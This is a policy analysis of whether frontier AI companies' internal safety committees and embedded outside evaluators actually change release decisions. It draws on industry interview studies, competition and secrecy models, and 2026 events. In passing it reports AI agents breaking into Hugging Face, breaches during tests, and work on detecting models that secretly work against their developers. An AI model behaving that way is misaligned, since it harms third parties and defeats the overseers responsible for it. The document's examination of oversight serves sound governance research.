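In an open letter to the SSC and the SAG in October, the three dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to halt the development of models that would be harder to monitor, according to reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*, which cites CNBC. This was an unusual test of the committees because the request was public. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the principle of keeping its most advanced models monitorable and was investing substantial resources in this, but the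 reply did not commit it to the halt.

The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. OpenAI had asked METR, a research firm, to investigate the Hugging Face attack independently. Forlini (2026) writes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of the researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. Korbak said he had been told that he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the attack, and told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct.

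OpenAI did not end that work. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, which it presented as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. In September, Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of that pledge. The letter, the pledge and the accord all gave OpenAI reason to sign, so it is unclear how much the letter contributed, or whether either committee took up the researchers' case.

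The assessors might learn something about the committees incidentally, but the rules would make it hard to publish. Apollo Research, which is sending a team of six for four months, cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If a researcher told Apollo that the SAG had opposed a launch and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could publish the claim only if it could establish it independently. Otherwise, Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

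Two days after the agreements, OpenAI published the post that says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG. This could mean that the SAG reviews the most serious determinations, or only that the company is free to consult it. On either reading, the post doesn't establish that the SAG reviewed the pauses or the cancelled release.

The same problem arises with OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which advises the company on how its products affect users rather than on frontier risks. OpenAI planned an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. Without a dated record of the council's advice, a delay to that plan would not show that OpenAI had followed the advice, because the company could also have delayed to improve its age checks or avoid bad publicity.

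### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic made a similar decision in 2025 without a committee like the SAG. When it released Claude Opus 4 that May, it switched on stricter safeguards before it had established that the model needed them. OpenAI applied much the same reasoning to Astra fifteen months later. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was responsible for approving such decisions.

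This suggests that a published rule and a willing executive can be enough to produce caution, which makes it harder to argue that OpenAI needed the SAG to reach its decision on Astra. Committees may still be useful, since Anthropic's executives knew that the board and the LTBT would see summaries of the test results, and that may have influenced them.

In August 2026 Anthropic said it had also halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The timing was similar to that of OpenAI's first pause, and Anthropic had also had incidents. The Indian Express notes that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, reported some incidents months after they happened. LBC reports that when MPs questioned the companies in the autumn, Anthropic's Lord Booth-Smith called its safety processes "rigorous" and said the company thought its deployed models were safe. His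 statement does not show who decided on the pause or whether anyone argued against it.

Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council has a more obvious role because it advises on development as well as deployment. Breaches during the company's tests in 2026 were the kind of event it should have been told about. It is not publicly known whether it was told, or whether the company changed anything on its advice. The most useful facts would be the dates when the council heard of the breaches and when testing resumed.

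In 2025, Meta moved to automate many of the risk reviews of its products. Software can apply a rule faster and more consistently than a committee can, and it leaves people more time for difficult cases. But human reviewers then see only the cases the software passes on, so the most influential decision is where to set the threshold for human review. A committee with no say in that threshold could review every case it receives and still miss most of the risk.

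Meta also delayed its Muse model in 2026, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attributed the delay to safety and security concerns. Even with better records, it would be difficult to credit a committee with the delay. A leadership team does the reviewing at Meta, so the people who gave the advice may also have made the decision.

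## What do people who do this work inside companies report?

Technology companies review the risks of their AI products more formally than they did around 2019, but the staff who carry out the reviews say they can seldom stop or delay a launch. Researchers have mostly interviewed people on ethics or "responsible AI" teams, which try to make products fairer, safer, more private and easier to understand. These people were not on safety committees, but their experience is relevant because, like an advisory committee, they had to persuade the people in charge of a product to change it.

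### What 161 studies found

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies that gathered evidence from people working on AI in industry. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They stopped collecting studies in August 2025.

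Deng and colleagues found that companies had made progress. In the early studies, engineers often discovered bias by chance or looked for it only after someone outside the company complained. From about 2023, more people described set procedures, specialised jobs and required documents. For some employees, good documentation had become part of how the company judged their performance. Deng and colleagues also cite four studies in connection with steering committees or oversight boards that try to turn general principles into product requirements.

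However, more than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies put building and launching AI ahead of this work. Leaders resisted precautions that would cost money or delay a launch. Boards that review algorithms were still fairly rare and often lacked clear authority, resources or a place in the normal development process, although Deng and colleagues cite only two studies for this. Companies may be more willing to set up a committee that writes policy than one that judges individual products.

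The number of papers that mention a problem doesn't show how many companies have it, since several papers may describe the same large employers. The evidence is also mostly self-reported. Interviews were the main method in 106 studies, while only three included structured observation of people at work and two included controlled experiments. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, which might have made them kinder to companies like Microsoft, but their conclusions are not very flattering to the industry.

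### Reviews that start too late

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why formal policies may change so little. The researchers interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at large technology and consulting companies, and spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars. They concluded that the companies' policies, daily practices and results were disconnected from one another.

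Product teams were mostly friendly to the ethics staff, but often asked for advice only after they had trained a model and were about to deploy it. That left little time to fix problems before the deadline, if they could be fixed at all. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined a project at the design stage, because their suggestions could still change its direction. Company leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations, so product teams had little reason to invite a review that might delay a launch.

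Starting a review earlier does not help if the launch is already certain. Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024, *Minimum Viable Ethics*) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. One of them, an applied scientist, joined the work on a major product three months before its launch. The message was, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The scientist's company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, so the review could have looked complete on paper.

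Late reviews also favour superficial fixes. One participant recommended measures that a team could add at the end, because it was too late to suggest collecting better data. Another described a list of blocked terms that a company introduced before public demonstrations of its products, which broke other systems at the company. A committee that recommended such a list could truthfully say it had changed the product. Evidence that plans changed after a review is therefore more convincing if it also shows that the change reduced the risk.

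### What companies reward

Many companies have a "North Star" metric, the main number that teams try to improve, such as revenue or user engagement. Ali and colleagues interviewed a person they call James, who had been an intern at a company that depended on engagement. His job was to look for evidence that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than making the product slower or harder to use. He never saw evidence strong enough to make that case, and the company's data systems were poorly suited to finding it.

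A safety committee can run into the same problem. If a launch goes ahead whenever the evidence of harm is inconclusive, the committee needs proof to stop it, and that proof may not exist until the harm has happened. The committee would have more influence if the product team had to show that the launch was safe.

Individual careers also depend on launches. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers, who coordinate the engineers, designers and others working on a product. One said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", and that stopping people from launching without telling them how to proceed was a disaster for the company. Even a product manager who agrees with a committee's concerns may therefore lose a promotion by acting on them.

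Smith and colleagues also surveyed 303 people in product roles. Only 37% said a lack of incentives made it hard to use generative AI responsibly, while 77% said it was unclear what responsible use looked like. This suggests that a committee could help simply by setting clear requirements. But the survey included people who only used AI tools in their jobs, and about a quarter worked in product marketing. The percentages may be quite different among people who build AI systems.

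### Who owns the decision?

Ethics staff in studies by Ali and colleagues and by Ahlawat and colleagues said that the product team had the power to change a product. Some thought this was right. They saw their job as providing good information, and thought others were better placed to weigh it against cost and usefulness.

Most of the product managers said they followed standards set by senior leaders, and they had less independent authority than their colleagues thought. Some also assumed that another team was handling the risks. One, at an organisation with many layers of approval, said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this." Schuett and colleagues warned that an ethics board could lead other teams to make the same assumption.

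The product managers may have understated their power, since that reduces their share of the blame. But if they were right, a committee that advises product managers may be advising people who don't think the decision is theirs. It would do better to find out which executive can delay the launch and get an answer from that person.

Other managers saw no need for advice. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team, because each product team had its own standards and problems "rarely surface". Yet academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

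Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about this work. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. The sample is tiny, but it bears on the claim that committees have influence mainly because people change their plans to avoid objections, since product managers can't anticipate objections from a group they have never heard of.

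### Depending on favours

Ethics teams often lacked the money, data and engineers for a thorough review, so they had to ask the product team for help. Some tried to persuade product teams to pay for new data or extra testing from their own project budgets. One participant in Ahlawat and colleagues' study could not access a version of a product that behaved as it would for users. The only way to test the product properly was to write custom programs that collected its outputs.

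This dependence makes it risky to criticise a product team. One woman told Ali and colleagues that she needed good relationships with engineers, so she had to contact them often enough to get the work done without annoying them. Staff put more effort into teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on the others, so the products that most needed a review may have been the least likely to get one.

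Favours also disappear when people move. James had three bosses during his three-month internship. Companies reorganised their teams so often that ethics staff lost useful contacts and sometimes repeated work others had already tried. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed were laid off, and at one company a volunteer informally took over some of a laid-off senior ethics employee's work. A standing committee with a right to see every major launch should survive such changes better than a network of personal contacts, but its members still need people who will tell them what is wrong.

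People who raise concerns inside companies may be taking a risk. One former employee of a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that loudly calling for "more brakes" had been risky because the process did not provide for it. Another interviewee, Dave, had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to have to become a whistleblower if a serious problem appeared near a launch, and he saw no protections for whistleblowers. Interviewees thought these pressures were especially hard on people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to raising concerns.

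A committee can reduce this risk by making objections part of the procedure. A few interviewees worked at companies that assessed the impact of every product at the start of development. If the assessment found a "sensitive use", a committee had to review and approve the product. These interviewees mostly liked the system because it caught problems that teams with little training in ethics would have missed. It also meant no single employee had to decide whether to call for a halt.

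### What gives reviewers more influence

The most developed companies in Ahlawat and colleagues' study had made ethics review a normal part of releasing a product, alongside the reviews for privacy, security and accessibility. Ethics review had sometimes started as optional, and ethics staff had to go from team to team asking people to take part. Once leaders made it compulsory, product teams expected it and had to think about possible harms in advance. Senior leaders sometimes read the documents closely enough to notice that a team might have picked flattering data. Teams had to make essential changes before release but could leave less urgent ones for later.

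In one negotiation over a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team refused to limit a feature that it thought would help sell the product, but it accepted more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system. This is fairly good evidence of a changed decision, since the two teams disagreed and the product team made some concessions. However, the account comes from a participant on the ethics side.

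Legal requirements were the most effective argument. According to one participant, if a single lawyer says the law requires something, it "will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Ethics staff also gained influence during a public crisis, and some of the changes they made then lasted. At other times, they often presented their concerns as product quality problems.

These arguments work only for some risks. One product manager said there was virtually no way to get fairness work done if skipping it posed no legal risk in the near future and doing it made the product noticeably worse. Ahlawat and colleagues call this "minimum viable ethics", because companies deal with what the law or the product's success requires and neglect the rest. A frontier developer's safety committee might similarly find it easy to enforce what its company's framework covers and hard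 to get attention for anything else.

Support from leaders and a written policy also seem to help. In Smith and colleagues' survey, respondents whose leaders were committed to responsible AI had about two to four times the odds of having adopted each responsible practice. Respondents whose company had a policy on generative AI had 14 times the odds of having adopted adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

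Smith and colleagues describe this as making the practice fourteen times more likely, but the figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. Suppose that 5% of people without a policy do such testing. Their odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.05. Multiplying those odds by 14.4 gives about 0.76, which is a probability of 43%, or about nine times the original 5%. That multiple would be smaller if more people without a policy did the testing. Only 14% of the respondents, or about 43 people, had done any adversarial testing, so the estimate is probably imprecise. A company that cares about safety is also likely both to write a policy and to test its products, even if the policy has no effect on the testing.

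Clear incentives were associated with expensive practices such as audits, but not reliably with cheaper practices that people can do on their own, such as protecting private data. A committee is therefore likely to need leaders' support most when it asks for an expensive test or a delay.

People in the industry had thought for some time that reviewers needed more authority. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI projects in industry, and discussed their early findings at a workshop during a machine learning conference. At that time, companies mostly reacted to outside pressure, and company-wide frameworks and metrics were only starting to appear. One recommendation from the workshop was to give people at several levels of a company veto power.

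Two years later, some of the companies in Ahlawat and colleagues' study had detailed release reviews, but product teams still usually made the final decision. Companies may have been more willing to add procedures than to give up control. The two studies were based on interviews with different people, though, so they can't show how any one company changed.

Ahlawat and colleagues also suggest a way for companies to check whether a review has any effect. If a company measures bias whenever it updates a product, it can count how often it approves an update that exceeds the limit. A safety committee could similarly count the launches that went ahead despite its warnings. Outsiders would learn more from this count than from the number of vetoes, although a company could lower the count by setting a looser limit.

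### Who is missing from the studies

The people who agreed to an interview may not be typical. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. Former employees with a grievance may have been especially willing to talk, which would make companies look worse than they are, though the employees with most to fear may have stayed silent, which would have the opposite effect. The researchers withheld the names of people and usually of companies, so nobody else can check a particular story, but separate studies found similar complaints.

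We also hear mostly from people who gave advice, and seldom from the executives who rejected it. An executive might say that the advice was weak, or that someone else had already raised the same point. The ethics staff often did not know whether their advice had mattered. Many of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants could describe in detail how they found and measured a problem, but admitted they had little insight into how the product team made its final decision. If people inside a company can't tell whether they had any effect, a committee's belief that it is influential is not very strong evidence.

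Many of the studies concern fairness, privacy or transparency, so it is hard to know how well their findings apply to catastrophic risks. Engineers asked one of Ali and colleagues' interviewees whether a model had to reach 80% or 85% on a fairness test, and there was often no clear answer. OpenAI's framework avoids some of this difficulty by requiring staff to choose in advance which scores suggest a dangerous capability. Executives may also take a disaster more seriously than a biased product. But ethics staff found it hard to argue for precautions against speculative harms, and a catastrophe that has never happened is more speculative than bias that staff can measure today.

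Few of the participants probably worked at the companies that now train the most capable models. The companies in Ali and colleagues' study each had at least about 6,000 employees, which would have excluded OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022. Deng and colleagues write that most of the studies they reviewed did not focus on generative AI, and they call for research at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. They recommend that researchers follow teams inside companies for long periods instead of relying on single interviews. A researcher who did this could compare a committee's advice with the decision as it was made, but would need the company's permission.

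## How do competition and secrecy affect what a committee can do?

Competition gives a developer more to lose from a delay, so a committee needs stronger evidence to get one. Secrecy makes that evidence harder to obtain and keeps outsiders from learning whether anyone acted on it. Neither fully determines what developers do, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026 while competing hard with each other.

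### How a rival's launch changes the decision

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's new model has a 2% chance of causing an accident that would cost the company $10 billion. Its safety committee recommends four more weeks of work, which would cut that chance to 1%. The delay would reduce the expected loss by 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. If each week of waiting costs $20 million in lost sales, the delay costs $80 million, so the company waits.

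Suppose a company is delaying a model on its safety committee's advice when a rival launches a similar one. Customers start to leave, and each week of waiting now costs the company $40 million. It releases the model immediately, although neither the model's danger nor the quality of the committee's advice has changed.

| | Before the rival's launch | After the rival's launch |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the delay to the company | $100 million | $100 million |
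| Cost of the delay | $80 million | $160 million |
| Reduction in accident risk that would justify the delay | 0.8 percentage points | 1.6 percentage points |
| Decision | Wait | Release |

The committee now has to show that the delay would reduce the risk by twice as much. It could still do so if its tests showed a 4% chance of an accident. Halving that chance would be worth $200 million, so the company should wait despite its rival. But the committee would need those results quickly, and tests for dangerous capabilities are rarely precise enough to distinguish a 2% chance from a 4% chance.

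The company's calculation may also leave out harm to everyone else. If the accident would do another $40 billion of damage that the company would not pay for, the delay is worth $500 million to society as a whole, about three times what it costs. The committee would be right to recommend the delay, but executives who considered only the company's finances would still refuse. The fines under California's SB 53 are too small to change their minds.

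The rival faces the same choice. With these numbers, each company prefers to wait only if it expects the other to wait, so they mainly need a way to reassure each other. But if waiting cost more than $25 million a week even while the rival held back, each company would release even if it expected the other to wait, and an agreement to wait would need someone to enforce it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

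OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

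If a terrorist can already get help from one model, withholding a second prevents less harm. This argument works for misuse but not for accidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the damage did not depend on what other companies had released. Stelling and colleagues also found that several of the 12 companies they studied measured risk relative to competitors, and they warned that this could weaken the whole industry's standards over time.

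Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under the original 2023 version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped this unconditional promise and separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

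Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

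In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. The federal government had made little progress on AI safety. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards that future models would need, such as security against the most capable states. Some of these problems would exist even if Anthropic had no competitors, so competition was only part of the explanation.

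Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

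Neither promise covers the worked example, in which a rival has just launched a similar model and nobody knows how good its safeguards are. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the company can still choose to pause, but executives haven't promised to do so in a case like the example, so a committee can't hold them to it.

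The rewrite did give Anthropic's overseers more power in one respect. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the company's risk reports, along with any plans that depend on them, and tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. But if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that rivals already create, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Executives could avoid this requirement by basing their case on a different argument, and outsiders might not notice.

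Some critics had never trusted the policy. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, as saying he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a fair defence against the charge of breaking a promise, but it also means the old pledge never gave a committee much to enforce.

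Anthropic was still willing to pause some work in August 2026, six months after it dropped the pledge, but we would learn more from a long delay that let a rival take the lead.

### Less time to test

Competition can weaken a review even if no one overrules the committee, because testers may get less time. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with several months in the past. OpenAI said its tests had become more efficient, partly through automation. Automated tests are faster, but they are likely to miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

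Even a patient company can find it hard to finish careful safety studies before newer models arrive. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn whether its models could help people do dangerous biological work. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A committee in this position has careful evidence about an old model but only quick tests of the new one, and another two weeks would not be enough to fix this.

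Frequent testing can come at the expense of thorough testing. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, though it thought the risk was low. It then lengthened the interval between comprehensive evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. The change may have improved the tests, but a model can become much more capable in six months.

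### Can competition favour caution?

A company might also compete by being more trustworthy than its rivals. Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies copied each other's safeguards. It says this partly worked. Within months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies later introduced similar filters against bioweapons. Anthropic also says the policy led it to build better filters.

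This is Anthropic's assessment of its own policy, and rivals had other reasons to publish frameworks, including their commitments to governments at the Seoul summit. Stelling and colleagues gave 12 companies' frameworks overall scores ranging from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every point would have scored 54%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. So companies seem to have adopted frameworks more widely than the strict commitments that would help a committee say no.

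Companies may have a stronger commercial reason to avoid a disaster. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand, the owner of a security company, argues that models going rogue are "an actual business risk". If customers' reaction to an accident raised its cost in the worked example from $10 billion to $20 billion, the delay would be worth $200 million, and the company would wait even after its rival's launch. OpenAI may have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for this kind of reason. But customers can't reward a company for four weeks of extra work that it keeps secret.

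In September 2026, several developers publicly supported slowing down together. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development after researchers left the company and voiced concerns about existential risks. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised embedded evaluators, which Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as the first step towards pacing frontier AI development.

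If AI developers agreed to slow down together, each would lose less ground to competitors by waiting, which could help a committee that wants a delay. But each company needs some assurance that the others are waiting too, and secrecy makes that difficult. For example, Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safeguards applies only if it has strong evidence about those safeguards. An evaluator with access to several companies might be able to provide that evidence. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company has announced that METR may share what it learns about one with the other.

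### What committees are told and what staff may say

A committee can be misled even if nobody lies to it, since management and staff usually choose what it sees. Anthropic reduces this problem by letting many employees compare its published risk reports with the full versions. In February 2026, it promised to share unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance. By July, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required it to share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest would receive minimally redacted versions. Anthropic explained that some information was important to its risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grew. The change improves security, but fewer employees can now notice if something important is missing.

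The Long-Term Benefit Trust has gained better access over the same period. Since April it has had a right to regular briefings, and it can ask for an outside review of a risk report. Anthropic's choice of reviewers also needs the trust's approval. But outside reviewers receive a report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to finish these reviews before the board and the trust consider the report.

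Staff need to be able to say what a committee was not told. Non-disparagement agreements like the one Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, which OpenAI later dropped, could hide a committee's failures. Almost everything critical we know about OpenAI and Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board comes from people who had left OpenAI. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns, and not to stop anyone from revealing that such an agreement exists.

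Anthropic also lets employees report violations of its policy anonymously. They can choose among several recipients, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about that officer can go to a board member. The board receives a quarterly summary of reports, including those the company could not substantiate. The company promises employees protection from retaliation for reporting, but it investigates the complaints itself, so the arrangement works best when the people in charge want to know about the problem.

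California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks from retaliation if they report a substantial danger, either to the authorities or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Members of a group like the Safety Advisory Group would probably qualify, but the law does not seem to protect them if they take the same information to a journalist.

Employees may also be unsure which conversations are allowed. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote in a post on X reported by CNBC that former colleagues worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to him or to outside groups. OpenAI disputes his account of the dismissals. Even if the fear is unfounded, it could stop an employee from warning a committee or an evaluator.

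### What can outsiders learn from a quiet year?

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that we initially think a committee is equally likely to be effective or symbolic. An effective committee has a 20% chance of visibly stopping something in a given year if the company keeps its proceedings secret, and an 80% chance if the company discloses them. A symbolic committee has a 5% chance in either case, perhaps because the company credits it with a decision that executives had already made.

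If a committee is initially 50% likely to be effective, a year without a visible stop lowers that probability more under disclosure than under secrecy. Under secrecy, such a year would occur 80% of the time with an effective committee and 95% of the time with a symbolic one, so the probability falls to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.95), or about 46%. Under disclosure, it would occur only 20% of the time with an effective committee and still 95% of the time with a symbolic one, so the probability falls to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.95), or about 17%.

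| What outsiders see | Probability of an effective committee under secrecy | Probability under disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| One year without a visible stop | 46% | 17% |
| Three years without a visible stop | 37% | 1% |
| A visible stop in the first year | 80% | 94% |

If the years are independent, as the three-year figures assume, outsiders would need about nine quiet years under secrecy to learn as much as they would from one quiet year under disclosure.

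Secrecy helps a symbolic committee, because its inactivity looks almost normal, and keeps an effective one from showing that it works. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is more secretive than open, since its proceedings are confidential.

The 80% figure may be too high, because engineers may fix most problems before the committee sees them. If so, an effective committee might visibly stop something only 40% of the time, even under disclosure. A year with no visible stops would then lower the probability that the committee is effective to 39% rather than 17%.

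### Reasons to keep some things secret

A safety committee has good reasons to keep secrets. A report that explains exactly how a model could help someone make a weapon might be dangerous. Details of a company's training methods or computing power could help its competitors, and a company that feared leaks might tell its committee less. Members may also be more willing to criticise an executive's plan in private, and to change their minds later.

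Companies also want time to fix a problem before others can exploit it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI asked for this in September. Security researchers commonly give software companies similar notice. Permanent secrecy about a weakness the company has already fixed is much harder to justify.

These arguments apply to some facts more than others. The details of a biological test may need protection for years, but the date of a committee meeting is harmless. A company could withhold the test results and still reveal that the committee had opposed a launch. Only the argument about frank discussion clearly applies to the advice itself, and the company could reduce that problem by publishing the advice a year or two later without members' names.

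Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes a compromise in which evaluators see information that the company can't publish and tell the public what they concluded. Anthropic's policy applies the same idea to its risk reports. The company must disclose each redaction and try to give a brief reason, and when it commissions an outside review, the reviewers must say whether the redactions are reasonable. These requirements matter because Anthropic can redact any "confidential business information", which could cover almost any embarrassing decision.

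Confidentiality agreements have sometimes limited what outside evaluators can publish. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under such an agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published. Lawyers might reasonably check for trade secrets, but a communications team also protects the company's image. METR disclosed the arrangement at the start of its post, so readers could at least take it into account.

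### What have embedded evaluators produced so far?

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months instead of testing a finished model from outside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they could have seen problems like the Hugging Face attack at a stage when an outside test of the final model could not have revealed them, though Apollo hoped to do this work itself. Embedded evaluators can also examine a company's procedures, which may matter as much as the model.

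By late November 2026, the developers' promises had led to more agreements than findings. The table summarises the terms, based on the companies' announcements and press reports.

| Evaluator and company | Main task | Important terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks from the company's models | Employee-like access, and METR will publish its results |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Examine how the company builds and deploys models | Anthropic pays, and the two companies have a joint business group |
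| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months, with limits on which employees it can speak to |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review the company's alignment tests | Six weeks, with nothing published about internal-only models |
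| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR seems to be the most generous, but the team is small. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. A small team can still find serious problems, but if it reported none in the rest of the company, that would not be good evidence that there were none.

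Accenture has more resources but is less obviously independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Nonprofits can avoid this conflict by using their own money, as Anthropic hopes some will, but they will then need donors who can pay for work at several very large companies.

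OpenAI's terms drew more criticism because Altman had promised employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that embedded evaluations did not yet have any standards.

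This restriction matters for research on committees because an employee who disagreed with a release may be the only one who knows that the committee objected. That employee is unlikely to tell an assessor if the employer must hear about the conversation first.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve the members of some assessment teams. Mother Jones is not a neutral observer, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* confirms that the rule applies to its own team, whose staff OpenAI can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, and plans to publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how these refusals affected its conclusions. It says that its access is not comparable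 to an employee's.

OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, but the Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings. Transluce can take disputes to the committee and can raise concerns with it directly if other routes fail. The committee will therefore have some information that does not depend on OpenAI's management, which makes it harder for executives to leave out a problem Transluce has found. If Transluce reports that OpenAI withheld something important even after a complaint to the committee, outsiders will learn something about the committee's influence.

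Outside evaluators can produce useful findings on short visits, but a company can give them more information than they can check properly. In earlier work, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack and published their findings. According to Mother Jones, they had six days on site over three visits and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

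thezvi notes that none of OpenAI's first four assessments will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI and Transluce intend to start a second assessment in early 2027 that might come closer. It would last about eight weeks and include access to information on how test results affect release decisions. The details are not final, and the plan does not mention the committees, but Transluce could ask who saw the test results before each release, what they advised, and whether the release plan changed.

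## Do government bodies that coordinate AI policy change decisions?

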